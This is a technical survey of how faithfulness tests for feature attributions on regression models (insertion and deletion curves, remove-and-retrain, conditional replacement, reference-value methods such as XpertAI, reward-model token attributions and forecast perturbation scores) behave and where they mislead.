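None of the three rules is the correct one, because each measures something different. A nearby reference shows what separates this collision from a similar one with a very different mass, while an average reference shows what separates it from the middle of the data. The choice of reference matters just as much for images. Hama and colleagues ran a deletion test on a photograph of an albatross, keeping the pixel ranking the same. The area under the curve was 0.27 when they replaced pixels with black and 0.98 when they replaced them with a blurred copy.

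### Insertion and deletion scores that disagree

With nearby references, a collision with a high insertion score usually has a high deletion score too. For Kernel SHAP, the correlation between the two scores is 0.820, falling to 0.587 with the average point and to −0.276 with random pairs. Integrated Gradients has similar correlations (0.799, 0.499 and −0.297), so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one attribution method.

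One cause is that mass cannot be negative, and the network never predicted a negative one. If two collisions have masses of 10 and 20 GeV, the straight line between them has an average height of 15 GeV, so a deletion curve can lie at most 15 GeV below it on average. An insertion curve has no such limit and can rise to 110 GeV or more. If the masses are 80 and 90 GeV, there is far more room below the line. Low masses therefore leave room for a high insertion score, while high masses leave room for a high deletion score. Random pairing produces both kinds of pair, which probably explains the negative correlation.

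Most collisions in the data have fairly low masses, with a tail of high ones, so insertion scores are higher on average than deletion scores. With random pairs, the gap is 18.6 GeV for Kernel SHAP. Random orders have a gap of 7.6 GeV in the same direction, so about 40% of Kernel SHAP's gap would exist without any attribution. Reporting only insertion would make every method look better than reporting only deletion.

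### Predictions for collisions that cannot happen

One random pair had an insertion score above 150 GeV and a deletion score near zero. Hama and colleagues call the insertion score anomalous because the masses in the data stop at 110 GeV. But the score is an area, so whether it can be compared with a mass depends on how it was calculated. If it is the plain sum in the formula for ABC, 150 GeV spread over the 15 mixtures between the two collisions is only 10 GeV per mixture. If it is the average height of the curve above the line, as the comparison with 110 GeV implies, the network must have predicted masses far outside the data. In either case, they traced the score to the network's extraordinary response to the mixtures. Random pairs can be far apart, and a mixture of two distant collisions may be unlike anything in the training data.

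Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients both correctly identified the features that caused this response, so their high scores are justified as measures of how well they describe the network's behavior on the path. But no collision can trigger this response, so a physicist learns little from it about why the network assigned a certain mass to a real collision.

Impossible mixtures are common outside physics too. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives examples such as people who finished school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic pressure. It also cites Slack and others, who built an unfair model that looked fair under LIME and SHAP because it made unfair predictions for real people and harmless ones for the artificial inputs that these methods create. Model builders can therefore deliberately distort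 the results of attribution methods and tests that rely on such inputs.

Picard and colleagues measured this problem for image classifiers. At each step of the insertion and deletion tests, they calculated the distance between the altered image and its nearest normal neighbour in the network's internal representation. The insertion test starts from an image with its content removed, and 80% of its score came from images far from normal ones. The deletion test starts from the real photograph, and 80% of its score had accumulated before the images were that far from normal. When both ends of the path are real collisions, the inputs furthest from normal ones are probably in the middle.

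The CERN data allow an even simpler measurement, because p_t² − pₓ² − p_y² is zero for a real collision. A tester could calculate this quantity for each mixture and report how much of the score came from mixtures where it is far from zero. Hama and colleagues do not report this.

### Training again without the top features

The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) avoids running a network on inputs unlike its training data. Hooker and colleagues devised it for image classifiers in 2019. It removes the highest-ranked features from the data, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much accuracy falls.

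Hama and colleagues adapted it to regression and applied it to the Bangalore houses and the CERN collisions. They replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of features, using the average from the training data for continuous features and the most common value for discrete ones. They then retrained the network with the same architecture and settings, and measured its error on held-out data. Because retraining takes a lot of computation, they tested only Kernel SHAP and Integrated Gradients, with five repetitions.

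Hama and colleagues ranked features by the absolute size of their attributions, because a feature that lowers a price can be just as useful for accurate prediction as one that raises it. As a control, they also ranked features by signed value, which should do worse.

The error curves were nearly straight lines from the error with all features to the error with none. Removing the top-ranked features raised the error about as much as removing those further down, whereas with a good ranking the error should rise steeply at first and then level off. The signed ranking did almost as well as the absolute one, and on the Bangalore houses Integrated Gradients even beat Kernel SHAP.

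Hama and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Either the two methods failed to find the features that matter for accuracy, or most features can be replaced by combinations of others. The second seems to fit the CERN data, since a new network trained without pₓ can recover it from p_t and φ.

But redundancy alone should produce a curve with a different shape. The first removals should cost almost nothing, and the error should climb only after the last copy of some information has gone. *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025) reports this pattern for a classifier trained on simulated, strongly correlated features. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 0.790 after the first two removals, then fell to 0.754, 0.707 and 0.681 as the next three features went. Straight lines are a different pattern, so redundancy is probably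 only part of the explanation for the CERN result. (Attributions differ from one collision to the next, so the test removes different features from different rows, which may smooth out a bend.)

Most of the inputs in the Bangalore data are yes-or-no features, which causes a further problem. If 80% of houses have no swimming pool, overwriting that feature with the most common value leaves 80% of the rows unchanged. The new network can still learn from those rows, so the percentage of features overwritten overstates how much information the test has removed.

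Retraining tests on regression models do not always give straight lines. *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information* (2025), which evaluates methods from the company Howso, reports results for a diabetes data set with about ten features. With one method, the average absolute error rose from 49.3 to 55.7 after two features were removed and to 61.3 after five. The error rose by 3.2 per feature for the first two and by about 1.9 per feature for the next three, so the curve flattens, as it should.

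A second run that removes the lowest-ranked features first could help to choose between the two explanations. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), which studies image classifiers, recommends running both orders. If a ranking is informative, the retrained model should be more accurate after losing its lowest-ranked features than after losing the same number of its highest-ranked ones. Equal results on the CERN data would mean that the ranking contains no useful information for this purpose, while a gap would show that it is informative, even if redundancy had made the first curve look straight.

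Even a clear result would concern a different model from the one the attribution explains. Suppose the original network uses only pₓ, not p_t or φ. A faithful attribution then credits only pₓ. If pₓ is removed and the network is retrained, the new network learns to use p_t and φ instead, with no loss of accuracy. The test would then count pₓ as unimportant, although the original network cannot predict the mass without it. Hama and colleagues similarly note that ROAR measures which features matter for a model's accuracy, not for a particular prediction.

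### Replacing features with values that could occur

Another approach keeps the original network and makes the replacements realistic. The tester draws a feature's new value from the conditional distribution, which describes the values that occur together with the unchanged features, rather than from an unrelated reference point. Nobody knows this distribution exactly for real data, so *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduces XAI-Bench, a collection of synthetic data sets for which it is known.

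Many of these data sets have normally distributed features. Let X₁ be the features to replace and X₂ those to keep, with averages μ₁ and μ₂, and let Σ₁₁, Σ₁₂, Σ₂₁ and Σ₂₂ be the blocks of the covariance matrix. The replacements then follow a normal distribution with

mean = μ₁ + Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ (x₂ − μ₂)

covariance = Σ₁₁ − Σ₁₂ Σ₂₂⁻¹ Σ₂₁

(Liu and colleagues print a plus sign in the second formula, which would mean that knowing more about the other features makes a feature less certain.) One of the benchmark's scores is the correlation between the features' attributions and how much the model's output changes when each feature is replaced in turn. Each change is the size of the difference between the original output and the average output over the possible replacements.

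Realistic replacement makes the test less faithful to the model. Suppose two features have averages of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores x₂. For the input (2, 2), the prediction is 2. Replacing x₁ with its overall average lowers the prediction to 0. With conditional replacement, the average prediction falls only to 2ρ, which is 1 when ρ = 0.5 and 1.98 when ρ = 0.99. At ρ = 0.99, replacing the only feature the model uses therefore changes the average prediction by just 0.02.

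Conditional Shapley values have a related problem. With ρ = 0.5, they give 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂, because knowing x₂ helps to predict x₁. An attribution faithful to the model would give 2 and 0. Liu and colleagues recommend a version that ignores the correlations for explanations that are true to the model, and the conditional version for explanations that are true to the data. Someone testing faithfulness therefore has to choose between a version that uses unrealistic inputs and one that credits features the model does not use.

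Liu and colleagues found that most methods scored worse on the benchmark as correlation increased, and that LIME lost as much as 90% of its score when features were almost perfectly correlated. Part of this decline must come from the test itself. In a linear model with weights wᵢ and features that average zero, feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ, but a conditional replacement changes the output only by wᵢ times the part of xᵢ that the other features cannot predict. That part shrinks as correlation increases, so even exactly correct contributions would lose points.

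The benchmark's scores can also conflict. Liu and colleagues simulated a wine-quality data set whose synthetic features had the same covariances as the real ones, and explained a decision tree trained on it. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for dependent features, had a correlation of 0.945 with the exact conditional Shapley values, compared with 0.825 for ordinary SHAP. On the retraining test, however, SHAPR scored 0.549, while random attributions scored 0.698. MAPLE, which combines a local linear model with similar training examples, did best on retraining with 0.818, but scored close to zero on the one-feature-at-a-time test.

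For real data, a tester has to estimate the conditional distribution, usually with a second model. Sarpong and Commey point out that this model needs checking too. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, the most relevant recent work for regression, Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid drawing replacements by training a model to predict f(x) from only the features that stay. When such a model minimises squared error, its prediction estimates the average output over all realistic replacements.

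This normally requires a separate model for each set of features, so eight features need 254 models. Olsen and Christensen used TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets, which takes a new data set as input and makes predictions without further training. On the Abalone data, which contain measurements of shellfish, the calculation took about 4 minutes, compared with roughly 12 hours for the best earlier method. (The two ran on different hardware.)

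The next table shows the average squared difference between the model's prediction and an estimate of that prediction from a subset of the features. Lower values are better, but even the best possible estimate would have some error because the subset leaves out information.

| Data set | Average correlation | Assuming independence | TabPFN, best version | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 0.89 | 8.679 | 1.135 | 1.239 |
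| Diabetes | 0.35 | 0.196 | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| Wine | 0.20 | 0.145 | 0.129 | 0.071 |

Methods that combine features from unrelated rows assume that the features are independent. Their error on Abalone is more than seven times as large as with TabPFN, so the two kinds of replacement give very different answers when features are strongly correlated. This doesn't make these methods wrong about the model, because the error only reflects how well they estimate the conditional average.

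The wine results show why the second model needs checking. The model being explained was a random forest, whose predictions change in steps. With TabPFN as the second model, the results were little better than under the independence assumption, but with another random forest they were much better. Olsen and Christensen therefore advise choosing a second model that resembles the first, though a tester explaining an unfamiliar network may not know what resembles it.

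*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) takes the missing values from the training examples most similar to x on the features that stay. It explains class probabilities, but the replacement step does not depend on the kind of output. For the CERN data, the mixtures would be closer to real collisions, though they would still violate the formulas slightly. Cohort Shapley, the method that Mase and colleagues advocate, averages the predictions for real observations that are similar to x on the chosen features, so it creates no mixtures. In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) developed a faster, gradient-based version and found that it had nearly the same ABCs as the original on a particle physics problem with 16 features.

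Cohort Shapley uses only real observations, so it can give credit to a feature that the model does not use. Mase and colleagues consider this an advantage for investigating whether a model treats people unfairly by race, even if race is not an input. It is a drawback for testing faithfulness, for the same reason as in the example with x₁ and x₂.

*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate realistic pictures, to produce altered images for regression models. It evaluates these images for validity, realism and sparsity. They could serve as more realistic replacements in a perturbation test, but how realistic they are would depend on the diffusion model.

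Realistic replacement can give misleading results on the CERN data because each continuous feature of an electron follows from its other features, up to a tiny error. If a tester replaces one of them and keeps the rest, the only realistic value is the original one, so the prediction stays the same. All 14 continuous features would appear to have no effect. Only the two charges, which do not appear in the formula for mass, could still change the prediction. Replacing all the related features of an electron together avoids this result, but the test then gives one score for the group and does not show how to divide it among the features.

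The charges allow a partial check on attributions. An electron and a positron can have the same momentum, so reversing one charge still gives a collision that could occur. If the reversal never changes the network's predictions, an attribution that gives credit to charge is wrong. If it does change them, the network has learned to use an irrelevant feature, and a faithful attribution should show this. Hama and colleagues say they investigated the charges in this data set but do not report the results.

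## Explaining a prediction relative to a chosen output value

At CERN, changing the reference collision changed the score of every attribution method. Letzgus and colleagues use a reference output value instead. Explaining a predicted number means explaining why the model returned it rather than some other value, so the user has to choose that other value first. For a classifier, the natural choice is the threshold between "cat" and "not a cat", but a regression model has no such threshold.

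### One house price, two correct explanations

The example house has a predicted price of 370 thousand euros. Suppose the reference house used so far, at 230, is the average house on the market. A new house of 100 square metres next door to the example house has a predicted price of 50 + 100·3 − 0 = 350. The seller may want to know why her house is worth 140 more than the average house, or 20 more than the one next door.

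| Reference house | Price | Difference | Area | Location | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average: 100 m², rate 2, 10 years old | 230 | 140 | 50 | 110 | −20 |
| Neighbour's: 100 m², rate 3, new | 350 | 20 | 60 | 0 | −40 |
| Elsewhere: 170 m², rate 2, 20 years old | 350 | 20 | −125 | 145 | 0 |

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on every row, so the rows differ only because they use different reference houses. Location is the main reason the house costs more than the average, but it contributes nothing to the difference between its price and that of the neighbour's house.

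The third house has the same price as the neighbour's, but area now has a large negative attribution for the example house. Many different houses have a price of 350, so choosing that reference value doesn't determine the attribution.

A tester who uses the wrong reference house can fail a correct attribution. The attribution relative to the neighbour's house ranks area first, location second and age third. This is the estate agent's order, which scored only half the best possible ABC in the insertion test from the average house. Similarly, the attribution relative to the average house scores only 40 out of a possible 100 in a test that starts from the neighbour's house. Letzgus and colleagues recommend checking that the contributions add up to f(x) − ỹ, where ỹ is the reference value. Passing this check is weak evidence of faithfulness, but the check would catch this mistake because one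 attribution adds up to 140 and the other to 20.

### Changing the reference value

Letzgus and colleagues start by defining the function to explain as

g(x) = f(x) − ỹ

Subtracting a constant from the model's output does not by itself change Shapley values or Integrated Gradients, because they depend only on differences in output. The user also needs a new reference point with an output of ỹ, or several such points whose attributions can be averaged. Alternatively, the user can keep the old reference point and replace g with max(0, g), but this works only if ỹ lies between the reference point's output and the prediction.

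In their example, two bidders offer 1,100 and 900 in an auction where the highest bid sets the price. With a reference value of zero, the Shapley values are 650 and 450, because either bidder alone would have pushed the price far above zero. But if the seller would not sell for less than 1,000, the seller may want to explain only the extra 100. After clipping, the first bidder alone yields 100 and the second alone yields nothing, so the first gets all the credit.

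Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) has no reference point to move, so Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways of changing the network. The first retrains it to predict g. The second, restructuring, rewrites its last layers without changing its predictions. It lowers every activation in the last hidden layer by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the remaining activations account for ỹ, and then explains the part it removed. In a small network for the auction, one neuron carries the sum of the bids and accounts for 1,000 of the 1,100. After restructuring for a reference value of 1,000, that neuron accounts for 50 of the remaining 100, and the difference between the bids accounts for the other 50.

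They tested restructuring and retraining on five small data sets, using Shapley values of the clipped function as the reference attribution. Unlike ABC, their error measure compares amounts, and it equals 1 for random attributions with the right sum. On average, the error was more than 22% lower for restructuring and 17% lower for retraining than for rescaling the original LRP attributions. On the synthetic Friedman data, with a reference value halfway up the output range, the errors were 0.124 for restructuring, 0.153 for retraining and 0.219 for rescaling. Results were much worse on Boston house prices, where even restructuring had an error of 0.61 at the highest reference value. Clipping is one of several possible ways to set the reference value, and these errors measure agreement with that choice.

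Retraining also creates a new model. Letzgus and colleagues trained a network to predict the energy of molecules, then retrained it with a non-zero reference value. The average errors were almost the same, at 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. When they stretched one bond in a molecule, the retrained network's explanation clearly marked the stretched region, while the original network's explanation hardly changed. But the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts, and the retrained one predicted 2.46. Because these predictions differ by about one electronvolt, the retrained network's clearer explanation can't be used to explain the original network.

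### XpertAI: one attribution for each part of the output range

Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, extend the clipping idea to the whole output range. They cut the range into bands of width τ and define

zₘ = min(max(y − mτ, 0), τ), for m = 0, 1, 2, …

where y is the model's output. They call each zₘ a range expert, although it is only a clipped copy of the output. For a price of 370 and bands of 100, the values are 100, 100, 100 and 70. They add up to 370, so the prediction is unchanged.

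An attribution method then explains each zₘ separately. For the example house, with the average house as the reference point, the Shapley values are:

| Part of the price | Area | Location | Age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 to 300 | 20 | 60 | −10 | 70 |
| 300 to 400 | 30 | 50 | −10 | 70 |
| Whole price | 50 | 110 | −20 | 140 |

A user's question becomes a weighted sum of the range experts, q = Σ wₘzₘ. To explain why the price is above 300, the user gives the last band a weight of 1 and the others 0, which leaves the third row. Area contributes more here than in the band below. The extra area alone does not lift the average house above 300, but it adds its full 60 once the location has changed. With a method such as Shapley values, the attribution for any such question is the same weighted sum of the rows, so software can compute the rows once and reuse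 them.

Integrated Gradients and occlusion need only the clipping. LRP also needs a surrogate, because every zₘ comes from the same output neuron. Letzgus and colleagues train this surrogate to replace the top of the network, with a separate output for each band. They randomly switch off some of its inputs during training so that it relies on the same ones as the original. A surrogate can still match the original's outputs while computing them differently, which makes the LRP version harder to trust than the Integrated Gradients version.

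### Higher ABC scores, and what they compare

Letzgus and colleagues used ABC in their main evaluation. They replaced features with those of real samples whose outputs were at the reference value, averaged over several draws, and added the scores for the two orders. They trained three range experts on each of five data sets and tested samples from the top band. One data set, rMNIST, contains handwritten fours, fives and sixes, which an algorithm arranged by similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Each digit has its own section of the scale, and the position within that section reflects how far the digit is rotated.

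| Data set | Rise in ABC with LRP | Rise in ABC with Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| rMNIST | 50.7% | 7.2% |
| Spanish red wine, quality rating | 19.8% | 10.6% |
| Friedman, synthetic | 12.6% | 1.9% |
| California housing | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| Diabetes | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Every score rose, but percentages hide how low some of the starting scores were. For rMNIST, Letzgus and colleagues also give ABC values for different numbers of range experts:

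| Range experts | LRP, direct | LRP in XpertAI | Integrated Gradients, direct | Integrated Gradients in XpertAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 9 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.36 |

Integrated Gradients applied directly beats LRP within XpertAI in every row. Someone who wants the most faithful ranking of pixels here would gain far more by changing the attribution method than by adding range experts to LRP. (With three experts, the LRP scores in this table rise by 40%, not 50.7%. The larger figure covers only the top band, which may account for the gap.)

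The comparison also gives XpertAI an advantage. The test starts from samples at the reference value, but Integrated Gradients used the average of all inputs as its reference point, and direct LRP did not use the reference value. A fairer comparison would use Integrated Gradients with the test's own replacement samples as reference points. Without it, the scores show that explaining the difference from the reference value helps, but not that range experts are the best way to do it.

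Wind turbine data with known losses can be used to check the size of attributions. A network predicted a turbine's power output from weather data and the angle between the turbine and the wind. Letzgus and colleagues added misalignments of up to 15 degrees to the data and multiplied the recorded output by cos³ of the angle, a loss of up to about 10%, so the loss in kilowatts was known. Direct LRP systematically attributed too large a loss to the misalignment, while LRP with five range experts came much closer on average. The known losses come from the formula rather than from the network, but they are the amounts a user needs to decide when to service the turbine.

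They also examined an age-prediction network, using photographs of people whose predicted age was above 77. Direct LRP marked the mouth as evidence of old age, while the range expert for ages above 77 marked it as evidence against. Replacing the mouth with that of the average face, which is younger, raised the predicted age in many cases, which supports the second explanation. (Both explanations used the α1β0 rule in the image-processing layers. That rule mixed up signs on the ocean maps, so direct LRP may have been a weak competitor.)

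### Curves that level off at the reference value

Letzgus and colleagues ran another check on rMNIST with six range experts. They subtracted the range experts' attributions from the attribution of the whole output one band at a time, starting with the lowest. After each subtraction, they set pixels to zero in the order of the remaining attributions. For example, if only the evidence for values above 0.5 is left, removing it should lower the output to about 0.5, where it should stay for a while. The average curves leveled off near the reference values, and the levels did not simply cluster at the boundaries between digits.

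In an ordinary deletion test, a ranking scores well if it makes the output fall quickly. This check also predicts the output value at which the fall should stop, and that prediction changes with the reference value. A ranking could produce one plateau at the right height by chance, but it would be unlikely to produce several.

An unfaithful attribution can pass the check at a single reference value. For example, suppose a network adds 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for three strokes of a digit and ignores the background, so its output is 0.9. With a reference value of 0.6, the attribution (−0.1, 0.5, −0.1) has the right sum, 0.3, but the wrong sign for the first and third strokes, which raise the output. The check removes the second stroke first, which lowers the output to 0.6. It then removes the background, which leaves the output unchanged and produces a long plateau at the reference value.

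The exact Shapley values for the part of the output above 0.6, relative to a blank image, are 0.133, 0.133 and 0.033. All are positive, so the check removes all three strokes before the background, and the output falls to 0. The exact attribution fails because the first stroke supports both the lower and the upper part of the output, so removing it affects both. A plateau at the right height is therefore most informative when different pixels support different parts of the range. Repeating the check after shuffling the range experts' attributions among the pixels would show how easily a plateau arises by chance.

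### Reward scores need a comparison answer

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number for the quality of the answer. Developers use these numbers to train language models. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers that people have compared, with a loss that He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, write as

loss = −log σ( r(p, y⁺) − r(p, y⁻) )

Here p is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer, y⁻ the other answer, and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73% that people prefer the first answer. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to the same prompt would leave the loss unchanged, so training fixes the differences but not the scores themselves. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, accordingly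 describe the meaning of a score outside such a comparison as unclear. (Some reward models learn to reproduce numerical ratings instead, and for those a single score does have a meaning.)

An attribution of a raw score always contains a comparison, even if nobody mentions it. Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, work through a toy example with the text "I like apples", which has a score of 2.1. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the example replaces tokens with a mask:

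| Tokens kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

The Shapley values are 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". They add up to the whole score of 2.1 only because the fully masked text scores 0. If every score were 5 higher, the Shapley values would be the same and would account for only 2.1 of the 7.1. They implicitly explain the score relative to that of the fully masked text, which human judges never compared with any answer.

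Suppose the comparison answer is "I like pears" instead, with a score of 1.8. Then "apples" contributes 0.3 and the other two tokens contribute nothing. Both attributions are correct, but only the second explains a choice between two answers that a person might write. Real answers rarely line up word for word, so someone would have to decide which parts to swap.

Koo and colleagues define the text to explain as the prompt and the answer together. Masking the prompt as well as the answer causes another problem, because the attribution then compares scores for different prompts, and the training loss does not determine the differences between those scores. A faithful attribution of the network would still have to include these differences, even though they may have nothing to do with what people preferred.

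Koo and colleagues used token attributions as per-token rewards when training language models, and evaluated the attributions by how well the trained models performed. On one benchmark, MT-Bench, a model trained with SHAP rewards scored 7.81, compared with 7.17 for a model trained with a single reward at the end of the answer. In a different comparison of the same two models, the SHAP model won less often (53.8% against 57.6%). Neither result tests whether the attributions are faithful. Before using the attributions, they also converted them into positive shares that add up to 1. For the toy text, this turns the contributions into 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05, and a token that lowered the score would get a positive reward.

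There appears to be no published deletion or insertion test on token attributions of reward scores. Such a test would be easy to set up using a comparison answer to the same prompt. In a test on the toy table, the Shapley order gets the best possible ABCs, 0.8 on insertion and 0.9 on deletion.

The closest existing tests concern other kinds of explanation. He and colleagues trained a language model to describe in words which behaviours a reward model favours. They then rewrote the lower-scoring answer to add the behaviour, which should raise its score, and the higher-scoring answer to remove it, which should lower its score. For one reward model, their best explainer passed the first test 65.3% of the time, the second 58.6% and both 48.4%, compared with 45.6%, 43.5% and 35.6% for GPT-4o without this training. The tests rightly use score differences within one prompt. But they also trained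 the explainer on the outcomes of such rewrites, so the improvement partly reflects that training.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) tested attributions of reward scores to 64 internal components of a network rather than to words. The score is a weighted sum of what the components add to the final layer, so each component's direct contribution is easy to calculate. Nadaf compared these contributions with how much the score changed when a component's activity was replaced with its activity on the less preferred answer. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for one reward model and −0.027 for the other, based on only three pairs of answers for each. On one pair, the last layers had the largest direct contributions, but replacing the earliest layers changed the score most. The two measurements can disagree even when both are correct, because an early layer can add little directly to the final sum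 and still supply information that every later layer uses.

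## Sales and electricity forecasts: tests for models that predict a series

A forecasting model usually returns several numbers at once, such as a product's sales on each of the next 16 days, so a tester has to decide which of them an attribution should explain. *PAX-TS* (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) gives examples of questions users ask, such as why the forecast of productivity at 15:00 is so low or how to increase the forecast's trend. A single list of contributions can't answer both questions, so *TempShap* (2026) keeps a separate attribution for each forecast step and each target.

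The inputs also differ, because they are ordered in time and resemble their neighbours. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) states the assumption behind perturbation tests, which is that changing an important time point should change the prediction a lot and changing an irrelevant one should barely change it. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's sales as the higher of the last two days' sales, both of which were 100, and the reference value is 60. Replacing either day leaves the forecast at 100 because the other day is still 100, but replacing both lowers it to 60. Occlusion gives each day 0, and Shapley values give each day 20. A test that replaces one day at a time would make both days look irrelevant.

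Replacing a single day can also create an unlikely series, such as a run of sales near 100 with one zero in the middle. Filling the gap from the neighbouring days looks more natural, but it may restore almost the same value and leave nothing to test. Kreuzer and colleagues instead change a day t together with its neighbours:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ + α · wₚ · wₐ · xᵢ

wₚ = exp( −s · ((i − t)/w)² ) for days within w of day t, and 0 for the rest

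Here α is the size of the change, s sets how quickly it fades, and wₐ is the smaller of xᵢ and xₜ divided by the larger, so days with values very different from day t's change less. If sales are 100 every day, with α = 0.1, s = 1 and w = 2, day t rises to 110, the days next to it to 107.8 and the days two away to 103.7. The altered series is more plausible, but the forecast now responds to changes in five days instead of one.

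### Area over the perturbation curve

Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, adapted a deletion score from classification and named it the area over the perturbation curve for regression (AOPCR). The input X is a window of recent data, and each cell of the window holds one feature at one time. The test replaces the k highest-ranked cells with random values of the same features from elsewhere in the data and records how far the forecast falls. For forecast step τ,

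AOPCR_τ = (1/K) · Σₖ ( F_τ(X) − E[ F_τ(X with its top k cells replaced) ] )

where k runs from 1 to K and E is the average over many random replacements. The overall score is the average over all t₀ forecast steps:

AOPCR = (1/t₀) · Σ_τ AOPCR_τ

The changes keep their signs, so they can cancel. Suppose a shop sells packets of coffee, and a promotion today makes some customers stock up tomorrow and stay away the day after. With s for today's sales and p = 1 for a promotion, a model forecasts

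tomorrow: 40 + 0.5s + 20p

the day after: 60 + 0.5s − 20p

For s = 100 and p = 1, the forecasts are 110 and 90. In this example, the random replacements for s average 80, and those for p are 0 or 1 equally often. With K = 2, the two possible rankings score as follows.

| Ranking | Falls in tomorrow's forecast | Falls in the day after's | AOPCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, then sales | 10, 20 | −10, 0 | 5 |
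| Sales, then promotion | 10, 20 | 10, 0 | 10 |

Replacing either input alone moves each forecast by 10 packets on average, but the ranking that starts with the promotion scores half as much as the other because the promotion's effects on the two days have opposite signs. If the test used the absolute value of each average change, both rankings would score 10. Another solution is to rank the inputs separately for each day. The formula allows this, but a single heat map for the whole forecast does not.

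The effects of random replacements can also cancel out. If today's sales had been 80, replacements of 60 and 100 would move the forecast by 10 packets in opposite directions, and the average change would be zero. Zero is the correct contribution relative to an average day, but it hides the model's use of sales.

The score is also in the units of the output. If the shop counts crates of ten packets, 5 and 10 become 0.5 and 1. Ozyegen and colleagues scaled their targets to lie between 0 and 1, so a score of 0.1 is a tenth of the range in the data. A single day of extreme sales would widen that range and lower every score.

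They also proposed the ablation percentage threshold (APT), which is the percentage of inputs a tester must replace, in ranked order, before the forecast moves by 10%. Lower values are better. The next table shows both measures on household electricity data, with the inputs that raise the forecast replaced first. The "simple network" has two hidden layers, an LSTM is a network with a memory for sequences, and the tree model adds up the outputs of 100 small decision trees. Omission is occlusion that replaces inputs with an average, taken over either the whole series or the window.

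| Ranking | Simple network: AOPCR | APT | LSTM: AOPCR | APT | Trees: AOPCR | APT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.0005 | 99.1% | 0.0000 | 52.3% | 0.0001 | 72.5% |
| Omission, series average | 0.0026 | 88.3% | 0.0857 | 13.0% | 0.0631 | 47.7% |
| Omission, window average | 0.0024 | 90.0% | 0.0688 | 13.2% | 0.0489 | 52.4% |
| SHAP | 0.0006 | 64.2% | 0.1138 | 14.1% | 0.0707 | 34.8% |

SHAP did best on both measures for the trees. On the simple network, it had the lowest AOPCR of the three methods but the best APT. The two measures cover different parts of the ranking. Ozyegen and colleagues set K to 10, so for a window of 168 hours with six features, or 1,008 cells, AOPCR tests only the top 1% of the ranking. APT usually goes much further down.

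AOPCR scores are not comparable across the columns. SHAP's score for the LSTM is about 200 times its score for the simple network, but the LSTM may simply react more strongly to individual cells. In *SEA-Net*, Rehman and Mondal (2026) trained the same time-series classifier with two recipes and got AOPCR scores of 12.06 and 2.46. The rankings from the higher-scoring version agreed slightly less well with the time points known to matter (0.643 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect). Longer training had made that version more confident, so every deletion lowered its class score further. Sales forecasts can't grow without limit as class scores can, because they have to match real sales, but two equally accurate forecasting models can still differ in how strongly they react to one altered day.

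*NVExplain* (2026) avoids the problems with cancelling and units by giving each forecast step a pass or a fail. A step passes if replacing the top-ranked past values changes its forecast by at least a set fraction, and by clearly more than replacing random or bottom-ranked values does. The fraction becomes unreliable when the forecast is close to zero. On four data sets, random rankings passed at 7.4% to 17.3% of steps. Rankings based on attention, the weights that some networks use to combine their inputs, passed at 54.2% of steps on weather data but did worse than random on two of the other three data sets.

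### Thirty grocery series out of 174,685

*How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) is the most direct recent test of attributions for sales forecasts. The data cover 1,688 days at the grocery retailer Corporación Favorita, with a separate series for each item in each store, 174,685 in all. Kechyn trained one network on all the series. Its design follows WaveNet, a model for generating audio, in which each layer combines values further apart in time than the previous layer does. The network takes 90 days of sales, 90 yes-or-no flags for past promotions and eight learned numbers that identify the series, and predicts sales for the next 16 days. Its inputs do not include prices or planned promotions.

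To explain a forecast, Kechyn divides the inputs into groups, such as the seasonal pattern, the recent trend and promotions. The method starts with every input at a baseline value and reveals the groups one after another in a fixed order. A group's contribution is the change in the forecast when it appears:

φₖ = f(groups 1 to k revealed) − f(groups 1 to k − 1 revealed)

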